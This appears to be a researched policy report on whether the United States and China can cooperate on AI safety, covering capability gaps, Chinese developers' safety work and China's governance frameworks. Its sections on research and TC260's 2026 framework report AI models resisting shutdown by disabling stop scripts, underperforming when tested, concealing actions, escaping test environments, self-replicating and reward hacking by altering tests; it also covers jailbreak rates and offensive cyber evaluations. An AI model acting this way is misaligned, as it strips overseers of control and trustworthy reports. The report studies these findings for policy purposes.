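# Whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI safety, and whether trade makes it more likely

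## What cooperation on AI safety would involve, and who would carry it out

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI safety cooperation between the two countries means joint or coordinated action by their governments to reduce harm from AI. It can range from exchanging information to accepting limits that the other side can check. The two governments held a single round of official talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed in 2026 to start again. They also compete, and the United States tries to limit China's supply of compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, so the United States uses export controls, which are government rules restricting the sale abroad of chips, chipmaking tools, models or other goods. Researchers and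 officials disagree about whether the two countries can cooperate on safety while competing, and about whether trade between them helps or hinders that cooperation.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

American models are ahead of Chinese ones, by about eight months according to the most detailed public estimate from 2026. The estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then, on nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

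CAISI scores models much as an exam scores students. It estimates a capability score θ for each model and a difficulty score δ for each problem. The probability that a model solves a problem is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points, while V4 scored 800. On this scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a problem that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

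A US agency grading a Chinese product invites suspicion, but DeepSeek's own technical paper also puts V4 behind the frontier, by about 3 to 6 months, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Much of the disagreement over the size of the gap seems to come from the choice of tests. V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 44% and 78% on a software exercise that CAISI keeps private. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, which makes cherry-picking less likely.

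News outlets have reported much smaller gaps. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% difference from Stanford's annual AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gave a Bloomberg Intelligence figure based on one benchmark, where a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. These are differences in score, and near the top of a test a few points can represent many months of development.

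Eight months is close to the historical norm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. The gap may have widened since CAISI's test. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the leading American model scored 65 points on a composite index and the leading Chinese model scored 47. However, the article's figure of nine months for the gap is a projection, and the index had changed its method a few weeks earlier.

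The lag matters for safety because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or alter the model. Neither government can recall such a model once it is released. An American company can keep a model with a dangerous ability on its own servers, but a free download may offer the same ability some months later. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models.

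### Risks in common and interests in conflict

Misuse by terrorists and criminals is the easiest risk for the two governments to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing the planned talks as a way to keep advanced models from "nonstate actors". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, suggests chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the most tractable early subject, since neither side wants third parties to acquire them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) provides a concrete case to discuss. The Chinese model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did, and users who host it themselves can bypass any safeguards it has.

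The United States and China only partly share an interest in preventing cyberattacks. Both would suffer if criminals used AI to break into banks or hospitals, and each would like the other's developers to make that harder. But each government also has its own offensive cyber programme. Asia Society warns that Chinese operations against American critical infrastructure make the subject sensitive, so a frank exchange about defences could also show an attacker how to get past them.

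Loss of control has less of this problem. It occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), classifies it as a malfunction rather than malicious use, and a malfunction of this kind gives the system's owner no advantage. It can also start a crisis. Suppose a fault causes an AI agent from one country to damage a power grid in another. The second country's government would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the damage was accidental or ordered, and a wrong guess would hurt both countries.

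In other areas, one side can gain only at the other's expense. Military advantage is the obvious example, because the models that write software also help with intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Here governments think in relative gains, judging their position against their rival's. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". If that is right, measuring the lead will not settle whether it is large enough.

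MacCarthy and Schonander say Chinese companies publish their models' weights to gain market share by embedding the models in infrastructure at home and abroad, and that Beijing would see American pressure to stop as an indirect way of holding the companies back. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities.

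The shared risks and the conflicting interests are hard to separate in practice. A terrorist might obtain a capable model through open weights, but releasing open weights is also China's commercial strategy.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Censorship is a further conflict, and the Chinese language makes it easy to miss. English separates safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Translators sometimes translate it differently within a single document. For example, the English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, issued in 2024 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, opens its principles for "AI safety governance" with a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative,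 and sustainable security".

Analysts disagree about what *anquan* means in an AI pledge that leading Chinese developers signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project (2025) objects that the word has another meaning in Chinese regulation. Standards released in March 2025 call for developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge helped to write those standards. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, two gave stock answers about government policy and named no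 programmes.

That is good evidence of what Chinese rules make companies test for, but weaker evidence of what the signatories meant, since a company can screen for political content and also worry about bioweapons. TC260's second framework, from September 2025, explicitly covers weapons misuse and loss of control. *Anquan* therefore has both meanings in official use, and a joint statement promising to "strengthen AI *anquan*" could satisfy an American thinking of pathogens and a Chinese official thinking of both pathogens and dissidents. Negotiators can avoid much of this ambiguity by naming the harms they mean.

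### Five levels of cooperation

People who debate whether cooperation is feasible have different kinds of cooperation in mind. This section separates five, from the easiest to the hardest.

The United States and China already **exchange information**, though often through third parties. Governments and international bodies nominate experts to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, although researchers from American universities helped write it. Calling this kind of exchange feasible means little more than that experts can meet and talk without giving away secrets.

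**Warning of incidents** takes more courage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The line is feasible if an official with real authority answers it and if each government is willing to admit to its rival when one of its own systems has gone wrong.

**Comparing tests** requires matching institutions in each country. Allies already do it. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, jointly examined a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In a US-Chinese version, both sides would run the same test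 and compare results. That is feasible only with a test both are willing to share, and a US executive order of June 2026 makes the American benchmark for cyber abilities classified. Access to models is also contentious, because Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model without it, and in Washington that can sound like a request for the technology.

**Adopting common standards** would mean, for example, that both governments expect developers to run the same bioweapons test before release and treat the same result as a danger sign. This would depend on whether each government can get its own companies to comply. China requires developers to file a model with the regulator before a public launch, while the American arrangements are voluntary.

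**Accepting limits that can be checked** might mean capping the compute used to train a single model and monitoring data centres. The two countries have no such agreement. One would be feasible only if each side could detect cheating in time to respond, and if neither expected the limit to leave it weaker than the other.

Much of the argument over the 2026 talks is about which kind of cooperation to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of testing methods and protective techniques, with no bargaining, and would put off red lines until the two countries trust each other more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants an agreement that constrains China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes something in between, with a crisis mechanism and agreed red lines on matters such as cyber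 operations and model theft.

The main question is whether talks without commitments achieve anything. MacCarthy and Schonander reasonably argue that if each side adopts a precaution for its own reasons, nobody has to verify it. But this works only for precautions that a country would take anyway. If a precaution would make a company lose its lead, each side has a reason to wait for the other, and exchanging best practices does not remove that reason.

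### The bodies that would do the work

Asia Society's briefing maps the agencies on both sides. These are the ones that matter most for the cases that follow.

| Country | Body | Part in AI safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI talks |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online content and clears AI services before launch |
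| China | Commerce Ministry | Handles China's export controls and trade measures |
| China | TC260 | Writes national standards for cybersecurity and AI safety |
| China | CnAISDA (China AI Safety and Development Association) | Links Chinese safety institutions and acts as counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes |
| China | CAICT | State think tank with expertise in testing and standards |
| China | Shanghai AI Lab | Researches frontier risks and how to evaluate them |
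| United States | Treasury | Leads the trade negotiations from which the AI talks grew |
| United States | Commerce Department | Runs export controls and houses CAISI |
| United States | White House | Sets policy and decides which agency leads |

CAISI is a government office that tests models itself. CnAISDA, which seems like its natural partner, is a network launched in February 2025, and the testing happens inside some of its member institutions. CnAISDA's strength is its people, and Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a profile of the network, lists among its leading figures the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. TC260 has more official standing, and Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing on TC260's second framework, calls it China's most influential AI standards body.

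Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals between the people who understand the models and the people who can make decisions about them. CAISI has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry conducts the talks but cannot direct the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planners or the army.

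This slows talks. Suppose the American side proposes a shared test for whether an AI model would help with nuclear weapons. CAISI could design part of it, but the Energy Department's nuclear agency has run the classified evaluations, and the security agencies would want a say in what China may see. China's Foreign Ministry would then have to take the proposal to ministries that have more authority over the substance, and both governments would have to repeat these consultations for every amendment. Bessent also has a small staff and must handle the trade negotiation, including tariffs, alongside AI safety.

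It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to poor organisation. A president who badly wanted an agreement could put one person in charge of it, so the poor organisation may partly be a sign that an agreement is a low priority. Asia Society grants that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental, and claims only that fragmentation helps explain why leaders who want cooperation can fail to achieve it in practice. It expected even a partial arrangement, with technical channels and a few narrow confidence-building measures, to take at least one to two years.

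## Whether Chinese AI developers work on safety

Companies would have to run any tests and follow any standards that the two governments agree on, so the prospects for cooperation depend partly on what Chinese developers already do. They do some safety work, and visibly more in 2026 than in 2024. Most of it concerns misuse, especially hacking. Research on loss of control comes mainly from universities and state-backed laboratories, and it seems to have influenced the companies that train the leading models less.

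The evidence consists of companies' promises, research and practice. Promises deserve the least weight, because a company gives up almost nothing by signing a pledge. Holding back a product or deliberately weakening it is much better evidence that a company takes a risk seriously, because doing so may lose it customers.

### Promises

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework setting a threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable and explaining how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not stay below the threshold. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

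According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments by October 2025. The article also describes compliance worldwide as patchy, so the Chinese companies did worse than signatories overall.

In December 2024 an industry alliance within CAICT released a domestic pledge, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others signed. Its text closely follows the Seoul commitments. Analysts dispute its use of the word *anquan*. In July 2025 CnAISDA reissued the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign the second version.

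DeepSeek may have objected to the new text, or it may not have wanted to sign nearly the same thing twice. At least one of its employees was willing to discuss extreme risks in public. Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with several legal scholars. The article urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier models, but one employee's participation doesn't establish DeepSeek's policy.

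### Research

People who follow Chinese AI safety in English tend to rely on *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that both measures Chinese safety work and promotes it. Concordia counts Chinese safety papers and tests Chinese models, and it helped write the best-known Chinese risk framework. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote an opinion piece in *Time* headed "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Concordia has also briefed Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and other foreign organisations on its findings.

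Concordia therefore has a stake in the answer. In its favour, it publishes the database behind its counts, and some of its test results are unflattering to the models. Its figures are usable, but two Concordia publications that agree should count as one source.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted roughly 130 safety papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It included only work on large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research, which left out a lot of safety work on smaller systems. The average rose from six papers a month over the first seven months to nearly 15 a month over the next six.

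The number of safety papers more than doubled, but this does not mean that Chinese researchers had shifted their priorities towards safety. Research on large models was growing quickly in those months, so the number would have risen even if safety's share of the total had stayed the same. Concordia's definition is also broad, covering watermarking and deepfake detection as well as research on models that might seek power.

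Concordia then identified the research groups behind the papers by looking at the last two or three authors on each one, since they usually guide the work. It listed a group if at least one of its members held such a place on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities. The few corporate groups included one at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. The count therefore mostly measures the work of Chinese academics, and it would be much the same if DeepSeek and Moonshot did no safety research.

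The most common subject in 2024 was alignment, the attempt to make a model's behaviour match human intentions. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, was rare. Some groups had begun to test for the risks that worry Western safety researchers. Researchers at Tianjin University, for example, built a set of tests that covers power-seeking and cooperation between AI systems.

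This work became more ambitious in 2025. AI Safety in China describes an experiment in which researchers at Shanghai AI Lab checked whether models would copy themselves without instructions to do so. In one scenario a system came under a sudden surge of load, and a copy would have helped the model to monitor it. In the other, the model faced a cut in its own operating resources. The researchers tracked four stages:

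- whether the model recognised that the situation called for action
- whether it formed an intention to copy itself
- whether it succeeded in making the copy
- whether it checked that the copy had served its purpose

Over half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The scenarios gave each model a reason to replicate, so the result does not show how often they would do so in ordinary use. But a laboratory would run this kind of experiment only if it took loss of control seriously.

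Other papers from the same months deal with problems that China's open-weight strategy creates. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. A team at South China University of Technology proposed a defence that teaches the model to give harmless, irrelevant answers to such requests, so that a request for bomb instructions might produce a recipe for coffee. An attacker who trains this habit away also damages the model's general ability to follow instructions. Researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University worked on erasing dangerous knowledge from models so that retraining cannot restore it. If either method withstood determined attackers, it would be very useful to open-weight developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

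Some of this research is already international. Peking University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton together built a test of models that design proteins, using 429 toxic and viral proteins. Attacks on the models' safety filters succeeded up to 70% of the time. Companies occasionally appear as partners in the 2025 papers. Alibaba contributed to one on interpretability, and 01.AI to one on search agents. By 2026, interpretability and the security of AI agents had become regular subjects in the papers reviewed in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

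### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese equivalent to the documents the Seoul signatories had promised. It sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it also crosses the "red line", the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend development or deployment.

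In a technical report, the two organisations tested recent Chinese and foreign models against these thresholds. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the organisations could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

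These results date from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the method is less dated. Shanghai AI Lab ran its tests on Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and AI Frontiers cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who saw the lab converging with American and British testers on both the risks and the methods. If the governments ever tried to compare tests, it would help that the two sides at least shared a format. AI Frontiers still described Chinese evaluation work as far less mature than its American and British counterparts.

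Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed institute, and its framework does not bind any company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks for their own releases, so outsiders can at least compare what each company did with what it promised. They can't use Shanghai AI Lab's framework to check DeepSeek in this way, because DeepSeek didn't write it.

### What companies did with their own models in 2026

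Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was the first clear case of a Chinese developer postponing a release on safety grounds. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would wait two weeks to publicly release the new model's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls.

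According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent those two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic handle the same problem by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and the requirement has no end date.

Two weeks is enough time for a few partners to find and fix some flaws, but not for the hospitals and small companies that take months to install an update. After the release, Z.ai's controls apply only to people who use the model on Z.ai's servers. Still, Z.ai gave up two weeks of sales and publicity in a crowded market and told its rivals and its regulator that its product was dangerous.

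Moonshot went further in October 2026, when it deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised tasks, while preserving its general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This approach suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because users can remove refusals fairly easily but would have to teach the model knowledge it never acquired.

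The restrictions had a modest measured effect. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed about twice as often but still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. Moonshot's stated aim also allows it to release models with any hacking ability that some other model already has, and closed American models are ahead, so the aim may not limit Moonshot much.

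The timing makes Moonshot's motive hard to judge. A week before the announcement, Beijing had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find vulnerabilities. Moonshot can hardly have filtered its training data in a week, so it must have started before the proposal appeared. But officials had been meeting large technology companies about model exports for months, and Moonshot may have expected the rules.

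In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a company-level department for AI data and safety, which TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) places alongside the main business units. In October, its research arm, Seed, set up a separate unit called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper that describes Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China with such a department.

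ByteDance has set up an AI safety and alignment unit, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The unit's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The unit will write rules for model behaviour, build evaluations and safeguards, and guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It also plans to work with outside testers.

The new unit is partly a reorganisation, since it absorbed ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which was already on Concordia's list of leading safety groups in 2024. Its direct line to Seed's leadership and its resources are new. According to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*, Seed is recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and has promised the unit computing capacity comparable to what its frontier-model teams receive. Ten people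 is a small team for a company of ByteDance's size. The promised computing capacity matters more, if ByteDance delivers it, because safety teams tend to lose out on chips when a product deadline approaches.

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, which happens when a model in training finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests meant to check its code. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking interests people who worry about losing control of AI because it is a small, observable case of a system pursuing something other than what its makers wanted. But it also makes a product worse, so DeepSeek would have to fix it even if nobody there cared about safety. The work is therefore better evidence of DeepSeek's technical competence than of its concern about safety.

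### What outside testers found

DeepSeek's safeguards were poor in early 2025, according to spot checks by two companies that sell security. Takashi Yoshikawa of the Tokyo company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions asked DeepSeek's R1 model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. R1 wrote the code and added a note that nobody should use it maliciously. ChatGPT and other models refused the same request. The Japan News' *DeepSeek AI Model Generates Information Usable in Crime* (2025) also reported that the American company Palo Alto Networks obtained instructions for Molotov cocktails from DeepSeek, and that its team thought DeepSeek had probably put speed to market ahead of security.

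CAISI made a more systematic comparison in September 2025. Its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This is the clearest comparison of Chinese and American safeguards, but it covers only one Chinese company's models from 2025, and CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to avoid those models.

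But Chinese testers, who had no such motive, found similar weaknesses. In 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as help with malware. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

AI Safety in China reports that when CAICT's testers described what they wanted in words, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models also rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. When the testers supplied code and asked the models to rewrite it for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

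CAICT tested no American models in this exercise, so its figures can't show whether Chinese companies do worse than American ones. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that CAICT also anonymises most of its results. Customers usually can't tell which company's model failed, which removes much of the commercial pressure to improve. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July 2026, with certificates for those that took part.

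The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how much the abilities that prompted these safeguards have grown. In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions tested seven frontier models against realistic networks. They found that none could get past real defences such as a web application firewall, and concluded that the models posed no significant threat in practice. In the 2026 test, UK AISI and CAISI set K3 two harder tasks.

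The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on two tests of K3. In the first, a benchmark called ExploitBench, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In the second, it had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
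|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the point of full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it was capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

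K3 helped with both tasks without objecting, and its safeguards did not interfere. The test can't show whether American companies have better safeguards, because the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. It does show that in July 2026 one of China's leading developers was offering a model that would attack a network on request. Three months later, the developer announced the restrictions on K3.1 Pro.

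Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks models over time. It tests what a model could do in a dangerous field and how well its safeguards hold, then combines the results into a risk index. Concordia reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference on July 19, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

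The index can rise because a model becomes much more capable while its safeguards stay the same, even if the company has not become careless. Some of the August increase may come from the change of version. The first-quarter finding is easier to interpret, and it fits the companies' behaviour. Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance all acted on misuse in 2026, but only ByteDance's new unit has a wider remit that clearly includes alignment.

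### Whether safety is more than compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people from Chinese laboratories at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and came away with the view that the laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

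This is an informed impression from unnamed people at one conference, but other evidence is consistent with it. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that Chinese model teams had mostly put safety and alignment under corporate compliance before ByteDance created its unit. Compliance departments work on what their regulators measure, and CAICT acknowledges in its 2025 report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions. In a joint test of DeepSeek's R1, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found "sensitive" material in 6% of the model's reasoning and called it a new kind of content security risk.

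The finding does not easily explain GLM-5.3. China's rules for frontier models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says the system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If that is right, Z.ai did more in August than the published rules required. It may have been acting on private guidance, or protecting its reputation with foreign customers, who provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue. These motives are compatible, and American companies also have commercial reasons for caution.

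Several of the people Graylin met answered the charge of neglect by arguing that if the United States cared about safety, it would let China have more compute, because laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The shortage is real. Almost every AI researcher interviewed in China for a Lawfare article on AI competition complained of it. But they were describing a lack of compute for training and running models, and a laboratory that obtained more chips might well use them for that instead of on safety.

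The argument holds better for some kinds of safety work than for others. Testing a finished model takes fairly little compute. The institutes allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for each attempt at the network attack. Ten attempts would use at most a billion, while developers train leading models on trillions. Publishing a risk framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, takes no compute, so a shortage of chips does not explain why none of the Chinese signatories had kept that promise by late 2025.

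The complaint about chips is most convincing for safety research that involves training, even though the people making it also want the chips for other reasons. To measure the effect of its data filtering, Moonshot needed a similar version of the model trained without it. A laboratory that can barely afford one training run will be reluctant to pay for a second to learn how much safer the first model was.

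ByteDance faces the same American chip restrictions as its Chinese rivals. If the safety unit at ByteDance's Seed does receive computing capacity comparable to that of the model teams, other large Chinese developers will find it harder to blame a chip shortage for how little they spend on safety.

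## Whether Chinese government bodies take AI risks seriously

Chinese officials write about catastrophic AI risks more often, and in more detail, than they did in 2024. But most of the binding rules for companies still cover the content that AI products give the public. Officials can publish texts as easily as companies can make pledges, so the rules are better evidence of how concerned the government is.

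### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, so comparing the versions is the easiest way to see how official thinking has changed. The framework is close to the view of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drew up the third version under the regulator's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and the regulator's technical centre.

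In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle concerned threats to human survival.

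Both of those versions treated loss of control as a possibility for the future. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee describes models that have already misbehaved:

- Some refused an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
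- Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

TC260 names no company, but the last item matches the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The preface also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. TC260 thinks this has begun to appear and that people should watch whether the technology advances beyond their ability to predict and control it.

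The treatment of weapons has changed less. The 2024 version already covered AI that makes biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, as a misuse of dual-use technology. In 2025 TC260 added a separate entry for knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In 2026 it gave cyberattacks a separate heading, and warned that attackers can give instructions in ordinary language and could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It also considered agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

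In the 2026 version, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, a familiar Chinese complaint about American companies. But it also concedes that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can repair every copy. This is awkward for China's own industry, because most of the leading Chinese models are open. If TC260 had written the text only to embarrass the Americans, it would have left this concession out.

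None of the three versions requires companies to do anything. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 version as non-binding, and China's Foreign Ministry presented the 2026 version as a set of recommendations. TC260 recommends that companies build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement, and match safeguards to the level of risk.

Officials were frank about gaps in AI testing when the third version of the framework came out. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of a state cyberspace institute described a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, from the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said China still needed routine professional testing to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.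 These tests are fairly basic, and a government that has yet to organise them is some way from checking whether a model would deceive its operators.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the Cyberspace Administration has become cautious about issuing binding AI laws and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. If so, a recommendation in the framework may later become a standard, and the people who write the standards deserve attention.

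### The standards group and the safety network

On March 20, 2026, TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, WG9. A group covering several emerging technologies, including quantum computing, had previously handled most of TC260's AI safety work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, which wrote China's best-known frontier risk framework with Concordia. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT and the national cybersecurity emergency team, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating information security.

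AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. He also suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Under such an arrangement, if Shanghai AI Lab found that a model gave no useful help with bioweapons, a foreign regulator could accept the finding without repeating the tests. The countries would have to trust each other's laboratories and agree on what counted as passing.

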